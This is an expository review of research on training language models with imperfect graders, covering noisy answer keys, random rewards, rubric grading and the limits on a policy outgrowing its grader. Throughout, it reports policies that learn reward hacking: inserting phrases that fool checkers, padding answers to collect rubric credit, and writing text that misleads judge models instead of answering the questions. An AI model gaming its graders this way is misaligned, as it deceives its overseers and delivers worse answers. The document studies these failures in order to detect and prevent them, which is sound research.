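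In mathematics, the grader is often just an answer key, which a weaker model may have written. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such keys by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B against its own wrong answers. They started with a dataset from earlier research in which every answer was labelled wrong. They found that 16.4% of the answers were right but had been mislabelled, usually because a problem had several valid answers or a checker had missed an equivalent form. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

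A policy trained only on incorrect answer keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10% incorrect keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Five training methods meant to cope with noise or instability didn't solve the problem.

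The policy could easily produce these wrong answers because it had produced them before. It earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation loop, because training rewards the policy for mistakes it already tends to make and so gives it little incentive to explore other answers. After training, the policy solved slightly more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but fewer when given several attempts.

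$J$ describes this case poorly. A grader whose keys are all wrong rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so its $J$ is negative and the policy should have collapsed. The policy probably avoided collapse because the grader's mistakes were specific to each question. Learning to answer 12 on one problem doesn't carry over to the next, but learning to finish with a boxed answer helps on every problem.

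A weaker grader's errors should resemble these keys more than coin flips, especially if the grader and the policy make similar mistakes, though a different model will also make some mistakes that the policy never would. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* tested the extreme case by replacing correct keys with strings the policy was very unlikely to write, which just wastes the affected problems. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training on 800 problems. After training, it reached 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced and 36.1% with half of them replaced.

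The same experiments help explain why the policy keeps learning. When half the answer keys were wrong, its most common answer became more accurate early in training on both correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. What it learned from the correct keys carried over to the mislabelled problems. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind accuracy on the correctly labelled ones.

Random answer keys can be worse than either. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answers, the policy's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. The policy would rarely match a random answer, but GRPO strongly reinforces a response that is the only match in its group, so a few lucky guesses may have dominated training.

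Human errors can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of the reference queries for 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain English into the database query language SQL. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original data than when trained on a corrected version.

### Which policies learn from weak supervision

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found more tolerance for much the same kind of error. The researchers replaced correct answer keys with the policy's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen2.5 models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models deteriorated once half the keys were wrong. So did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which their pretraining had probably covered much less.

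This conflicts less with Zhu and Kang than it seems to, because a policy can improve a great deal on its starting score and still finish several points behind one trained with correct keys. The researchers had also kept only problems that the policy solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could already find a correct solution to each one. Some of their "wrong" keys may also have been right, as some were in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned.

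The policies that coped best with grading error kept earning more reward for a long time before saturating. Saturation here means the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. With eight correctly labelled training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 along the way. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's training reward rose almost identically whatever share of the answer keys was wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the keys.

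A language model also judged whether each policy's reasoning supported its final answer. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning often didn't support its answer, even when the answer was right. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its poor results. Llama seems to have reached the rewarded answers without learning a method that would work on other problems.

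To test whether better reasoning would help, the researchers prepared Llama3.2-3B in several ways before reinforcement learning. They pretrained some versions further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned every version on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone. The version with both extra pretraining and reasoning traces did best in every setting, including one where 70% of the answer keys were wrong.

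The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on traces is necessary and that pretraining amplifies its effect. This conclusion fits their experiments with very little data or majority-vote labels better than their experiment with wrong keys. In the wrong-key experiment, traces without the extra pretraining produced no meaningful improvement, while the extra pretraining with final solutions produced a modest one. This model seems to have needed both more mathematical knowledge and practice in writing out its reasoning to improve despite wrong keys.

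### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones, even though a grader that accepts responses at random has a $J$ of 0 and should teach a policy nothing. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi, who review the dispute, report that the gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a harder exam that is newer than the model.

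Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's cap on changes in token probability. Because of the cap, the updates from random rewards don't cancel out exactly, and the remainder makes the policy even more likely to produce the kinds of responses it already produced often. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code, which happens to help on this benchmark.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from incorrect rewards to contaminated test data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

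A third group, Chen and colleagues, calculated that the cap's effect is too small to act as a training signal. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and argue that the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

These explanations are partly compatible. Contamination can explain why the gains were so large on an old benchmark, but something must still have pushed the policy towards the answers it had memorized. The studies used different prompts, models and caps, so their results don't show what that was. *Spurious Rewards* also claims that policies learn well even from wrong answer keys, but that claim is weaker now because its keys came from the dataset in which Zhu and Kang found many right answers.

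The dispute also affects how to interpret the noise experiments. If a Qwen model can gain 20 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, a high MATH-500 score under heavy noise doesn't show that the policy learned from the remaining correct grades. Rad and colleagues' results on code are better evidence of such learning, because their policy gained only 0.6 points when $J$ was 0.

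## What happens when the policy learns which grading errors pay?

Random grading errors mostly slow the policy's learning. An error that depends on some feature of the response is more dangerous, because training can make that feature, and so the error, more common. The error rate before training is then a poor guide to how often the grader will err later.

Suppose a policy solves 15% of its problems. One grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random. A second accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a certain phrase, which appears in one response in 500. At the start, the first grader makes about 25 times as many mistakes. But with the second grader, a response containing the phrase always scores 1, while an ordinary attempt scores 0.15 on average, so a policy that learns to use the phrase can raise its score more than sixfold without solving more problems.

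The policy can learn to exploit a grading error only if it sometimes produces the feature that the grader wrongly rewards, and if that feature earns a higher score than an honest attempt. A grader can have a glaring flaw that does no harm because the policy never produces an output that triggers it.

### Which errors the policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit. They calculated a feature's "exposure" by multiplying how often the starting policy produces it by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. In a training step with 256 responses, a feature that appears in 4% of responses and fools the grader 20% of the time earns about two rewards. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the grader 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy should therefore learn the more common feature sooner, even though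 the rarer one is much more likely to fool the grader when it appears.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using seven different graders, and tracked 14 kinds of degenerate response known to fool some graders. The original policy produced only 19 of these in about 175,000 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce each kind at a low, controlled rate. One kind took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it was the kind with the highest exposure. It was the kind that fooled the grader most often in only six of those runs, and the kind the policy produced most often in only two.

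Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of the responses to these problems early in training, so an accepted response scored far above its group's average and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds of responses, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. In two runs, the researchers made the grader reject the feature that had taken hold before. Another feature then took hold, only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had.

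The main runs were artificial, because degenerate responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs they made up only 3–4%, and exposure still predicted the result in all six. However, all the runs used the same small policy. When it was fine-tuned without any degenerate responses, it did not exploit any grading errors in 300 steps.

Rubric grading can reward subtler features. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a normal rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It learned soonest, by step 68, when the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers. It took until step 478 when the feature's odds of appearing in a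 good answer were about half its odds of appearing in a bad one. A feature that doesn't conflict with good answers seems to spread as the policy learns to give them.

The policy was slowest to exploit a rigid format after discovering it, probably because it could produce the format only 66% of the time even when asked. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

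### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how accuracy changes when the grader's errors follow a pattern. Their task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They built errors into the checker one at a time and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B against it for 500 steps. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on new problems, which was 20.6% before training.

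| Error built into the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response with a harmless opening word | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word linked to a bad habit | 0.6% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid the kinds of answers that triggered them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

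Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every response by about step 50. The scores in each group were then tied, which left no training signal. The harmless opening word led to a similar plateau, and the policy mostly put it in front of sound working. But the other word tended to appear when the policy wrote code and made up the code's output. Training reinforced that whole habit, and the policy stopped doing the arithmetic.

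To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a feature's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses with the feature would have if the checker made no mistakes. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the rest of their group. The researchers tested 51 three-word phrases, each in its own training run with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

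| Responses with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with good answers spread and caused a plateau. Phrases that went with bad answers faded if they were rare and caused a collapse if they were common. Two phrases that went with bad answers had almost the same conditional advantage, but one was about twice as common at the start, which was enough to make its run collapse while the other stayed nearly normal.

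Aggregate error rates would not have predicted this. At the start of the run that ended at 2%, $J$ was above 0.8, while the random errors in the first table had a $J$ of 0.5 and lowered performance by only a few points. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies did worse, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

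The harm also depended on how reliably an error earned reward. When the damaging word worked only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. When it worked half the time, the policy never exploited it. A likely reason is that honest attempts earn more reward as the policy improves. Once the policy can solve 85% of the problems, a trick that works 80% of the time earns less than trying to solve them.

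Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. In the runs that had plateaued, using the exact checker once every ten steps was enough for accuracy to keep rising, though more slowly than with clean grading. In the run that had collapsed, that schedule only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the exact checks.

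The same three outcomes appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model. A small instruction-tuned model never used the word that had ruined the other runs, so it was unaffected.

These experiments used deliberate errors on one simple task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in developers' unit tests. Such errors are often specific to one problem, which makes them harder to exploit in general. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on other problems. They also cite a model-based grader with a flaw that nobody had planted, which a policy learned to exploit in five of ten runs on mathematics problems.

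### A weak and a strong grader with the same rubrics

Medical and scientific answers have no exact checker, so researchers need another way to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the training grader, but its verdicts never affected training.

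The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The two runs in each subject differed only in the grader, which was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, the weak grader matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong grader matched it on 92.1% in both subjects.

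Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts and looked for criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, weighted by the importance of each criterion:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

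$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $U_k$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects that credit. For example, if the grader newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the credit worth 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Subject | Grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
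| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, whereas the two rose together with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel but were no less prone to exploiting the grader, as their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

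The starting rate of 39% isn't directly comparable with the roughly 10% of medical criteria that the grader wrongly credited before training. The 39% covers only new credits, and a borderline criterion can become a new credit just because the grader judges it differently the second time. The rise in the rate also doesn't measure only how well the policy exploits the grader. Real improvements get scarcer as training goes on, so wrong credits would make up a growing share of new credits even if their number stayed the same.

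The lower rates of 15–21% may also include some mistakes by the panel, because the strong grader agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel members did. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes this less likely.

HealthBench gives clearer evidence of harm. The policy with the weak medical grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. The weak grader still left the policy better than it had been before training, but the second half of the run made it worse. (The paper puts the decline at 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores work out at 19%.)

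In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence when GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either grader couldn't make one score fall while the other rose, because it would only shift that grader's curve up or down. But a bias that grows as the policy changes could make the scores diverge.

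### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined how the training graders went wrong. For each of 53,447 wrong credits, GPT-5.4 compared the grader's explanation with the panel's and described the failure in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three main groups:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave full credit for only some of them. A criterion might require three symptoms, for instance, when the response listed only two.
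- In about 35%, the grader credited something that the response had only implied or had left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In about 29%, the grader accepted something on the right topic that didn't match the specific claim in the criterion.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So the policies don't seem to have found a special trick, unlike those in the arithmetic experiments. They probably learned to write answers that touched on more criteria without fully meeting them, which led the graders to make more of the mistakes they were already making.

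### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

A reference panel is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself, and found one they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
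2. They measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response while it can see the rubric.
3. They remove the rubric and measure the log-probability of the same response again.
4. They subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it, and average over all the responses.

If the average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

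The responses the policy writes with the rubric in view make a useful target because it was already good at following a rubric it could see. Before any training, the panel scored its medical responses at 0.75 when the rubric was in the policy's instructions and 0.25 when it wasn't. Reinforcement learning with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. When the policy starts to satisfy the grader in ways that don't fit the rubric, the responses it writes without the rubric stop getting closer to the ones it writes with it.

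In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising to the end of the run or close to it, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked. The gap also had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, but any two measures that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly.

For all three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the best gap would have kept the panel's score within 0.13% of its highest value. Stopping at the best training score would have left it 0.45% to 1.81% below that value. The gap takes little compute to track and worked well here, but the benefit was small and each configuration had only one run. The gap also can't be used to judge whether the rubric is any good.

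### When the rubric is at fault

Even a perfect grader can give a worse answer a higher score if the rubric is incomplete. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. A short answer with four of the facts and no false claims scores 5 out of 10. A rambling answer with seven of the facts and three false claims scores 7, but many readers would prefer the short answer.

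Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical run with the strong grader. They asked the three panel models to compare answers from the policy before and after training. With the rubrics, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training |
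|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

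These figures don't prove that the rubrics caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics. The comparison may also have favoured the untrained policy, because the researchers told the judges without rubrics to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes what the rubrics had encouraged. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the trained policy scored well above the untrained one. The judges without rubrics rated its answers there only slightly worse overall than the untrained policy's (4.41 against 4.64).

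A better grader reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In medicine, the policy's overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (The medical figures are from GPT-5.4 alone, so the 0.95 differs slightly from the table.) A developer who sees quality fall as the rubric score rises should therefore check the rubric as well as the grader, because a panel that uses the same rubric will miss what the rubric leaves out.

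### Graders that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether having a grader write out its reasoning before it gives a score prevents reward hacking. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the standard for quality. They had it score a large set of responses from 0 to 9, and used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some graders learned to give only the score. The others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning. The researchers used each grader to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and evaluated the policies with gpt-oss-120b.

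On stored responses, the two kinds of grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b similarly well. The 14-billion-parameter grader that gave only scores reached 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned first reached 85.9.

The two kinds of grader led to very different results during training. Every policy trained with a score-only grader eventually showed severe reward hacking, with nearly perfect scores from its grader and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. A larger grader delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent the decline. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. When the grader was a reasoning model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the policy's scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with its scores from the grader, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

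The researchers read the responses behind this apparent success and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader had learned to write text that misled graders into giving high marks, rather than to write better answers. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The text also misled gpt-oss-120b, even after they rewrote that model's instructions to target the problem.

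The policy also misled a grader that was not used in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares models' answers, it scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, although it had only 8 billion parameters and mostly did not answer the questions. In another experiment, the grader used in training compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The resulting policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The policies based on the two Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark, so the effect depends partly on the starting model.

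Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning graders by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version had an agreement of 86.0, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter grader that had imitated that reasoning. Yet policies trained against it showed ordinary reward hacking, scoring high with the grader and low with gpt-oss-120b. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Graders that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe hacking than graders that wrote about 200, and neither matched the results of those that wrote nearly 1,000.

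Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision of a grader's reasoning makes the grader more effective. It seems at least as likely that a small grader trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learns to make the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits them gets undeserved high scores from both models. The policies trained with the other graders exploited mistakes that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so its scores exposed the hacking.

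Policies still learned to exploit the 14-billion-parameter score-only grader when the researchers gave it a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics did raise the grader's agreement on stored responses from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above that of the best reasoning grader.

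## Can a policy become better than its grader?

A policy can become better than its grader if the grader only scores its answers, because the policy can then find answers that the grader couldn't have written. This works as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Progress stops on questions where the grader accepts both equally often, and these tend to be the hard questions that a strong policy still has to learn.

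A grader's "ceiling" can mean any of three limits, which are often confused. The copying limit applies when the policy learns to reproduce the grader's own answers. A perfect copy of a model that solves 60% of problems also solves 60%. A student fine-tuned on weak labels can exceed this limit only by not learning some of its supervisor's mistakes. The discrimination limit applies when the policy writes its own answers and the grader can't tell which are right. The measurement limit applies when a developer evaluates the policy with the same grader, and may see no progress even while the policy improves.

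### Why scoring gets past the copying limit

Recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is very hard, for example, but checking them only takes multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference verification asymmetry. A grader that cannot find the factors can still score every attempt correctly, so the policy can learn to find them if it sometimes succeeds by itself.

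An unreliable grader can still help a policy improve. Suppose a policy is right half the time, and its grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers (45 of 55) are right, so a policy that learned to write only answers like these would improve from 50% to 82%. But if the grader accepted 60% of both right and wrong answers, it would accept 30 of each, and the policy would stay at 50%.

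Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of the policy's answers that are right, $T$ is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

The grader's own score on the questions doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if it affects $T$ and $F$.

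Filtering answers is closely related to training on them, though not identical. Dorner and colleagues consider a policy that earns 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. They prove that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the original policy with its rejected answers removed. In the example, that filtered policy would be right 82% of the time.

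This seems to conflict with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which a grader with any $J$ above zero eventually eliminates wrong answers. The difference is whether the grader repeats its mistakes. If its errors are random, a second round of filtering catches most of the wrong answers that the first accepted. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so accuracy goes from 50% to 82%, then 95%, then 99%. If the grader always makes the same mistake on the same answer, a second round accepts everything the first one did, and accuracy stays at 82%. Real graders repeat some of their mistakes but not all of them, so they fall between these two cases.

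### How strict grading can get

Many graders return a score rather than a verdict, so a developer can make them stricter by raising the pass mark. This lowers both $T$ and $F$, and the curve that plots one against the other is called the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the pass mark rises, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end, where $F$ is close to zero. It compares how quickly the grader starts to accept right and wrong answers as the pass mark comes down from its maximum. For a policy that is right half the time, a slope of 4.5 gives 82% again and a slope of 19 gives 95%. For a policy that is right only 10% of the time, a slope of 4.5 gives just 33%. The limit is 100% if some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

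A grader's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy can improve, because the limit depends on the answers with the highest scores. A policy can improve a lot under a grader that often confuses mediocre answers, provided the grader never gives top marks to a wrong one. If it sometimes does, the policy can't improve as much, even if the grader is usually accurate.

Early progress is also weak evidence of the limit. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B to pick out the good answers. The two graders were equally useful when the small model wrote only a few answers per question, but their results diverged when it wrote more. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the grader, the same early results are compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or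 100%.

These experiments filtered answers and didn't train a policy. Dorner and colleagues only suggest that the same limit might apply to reinforcement learning. It might be too pessimistic there, because the formula treats each question separately, whereas a policy can apply what it learns from one question to another. In the experiments with wrong answer keys, for instance, policies at first became more accurate even on the mislabelled problems.

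### How an average hides the hard questions

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on four-fifths of the questions, so $J$ is 0.8. On the remaining fifth, it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0. Its average $J$ is 0.64. If $J$ were 0.64 on every question and the errors were random, the policy could in theory learn to answer all of them correctly.

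Now suppose the policy starts at 50% on the questions where grading works and 20% on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 44%. With enough training it can reach 100% on the first group, but the scores on the other questions are uninformative. Unless something it learns on the first group carries over to the others, it stays at 20% on those, and its overall accuracy stops at 84%. Until then, training would appear to be going well, because all the gains would come from questions where the grader is reliable.

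### Where graders fail

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then grade one another's solutions without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems.

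A grader's $J$ can't be higher than the share of wrong answers it rejects, so it was at most 0.17 for answers from Qwen3-32B. If the grader accepted every right answer and both models were right half the time, filtering would raise the share of right answers among those kept to 76% for Llama but only 55% for Qwen.

Weaker models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for visible mistakes and found fewer in the solutions of more capable models.

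Problem difficulty mainly affected how graders treated right answers. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that graders rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. One cause is that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare results. When they wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Such a grader rewards the policy for agreeing with the grader's own answer, which partly brings back the copying limit.

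A more capable grader helped least on hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at around 0.65, or a $J$ of 0.3. In the other two subjects, graders that were better at solving problems were hardly any better at grading the hard ones, and on hard logical reasoning problems they did worse than chance. On medium-difficulty problems, grading ability rose almost linearly with solving ability.

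Weaker models therefore gained more from having their answers filtered. On one set of fairly easy math problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

If the same pattern holds within a single training run, a fixed grader becomes less useful as its policy improves. This is an extrapolation, because Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training. The models they tested are from 2025 or earlier, and current graders would presumably catch many of the mistakes those graders missed. But current policies also make subtler mistakes, so a grader's ability relative to the policy matters more than its absolute ability.

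### Questions the grader can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a grader can judge answers to questions it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses.

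Five of the models then acted as graders. In one task they marked a single answer as right or wrong, and in the other they picked the right answer from a pair. The table shows how closely the graders agreed with the experts when the graders had no reference answer. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Grader | Pairs, questions it had answered correctly | Pairs, questions it had got wrong | Single answers, questions it had answered correctly | Single answers, questions it had got wrong |
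|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

All five graders were worse at grading questions they had answered incorrectly. Those questions were probably harder to grade anyway, but that can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o's agreement on pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it was given a correct answer written by a person. Its agreement fell to 0.16 when the reference was its own wrong answer.

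Most graders still did better than chance at choosing between two answers to a question they had themselves answered wrongly. This margin over chance is what lets a policy surpass its grader, but it was small in these experiments. It was even smaller for single answers, and for GPT-4o the uncertainty (0.14 either way) was nearly as large as the agreement. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing answers to the same question, so the results for pairs may be more relevant to training. However, every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, often from models of very different ability, and a strong policy's own attempts would be harder to tell apart.

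### When the grader can't see the improvement

In the example where a fifth of the questions have a $J$ of 0, the policy stops improving at 84% accuracy. The grader would accept 90% of its answers on the first group of questions and half on the rest, for a score of 82%. A perfect policy would also score 82%, so this grader's score wouldn't change even if the developer found another way to teach the remaining questions.

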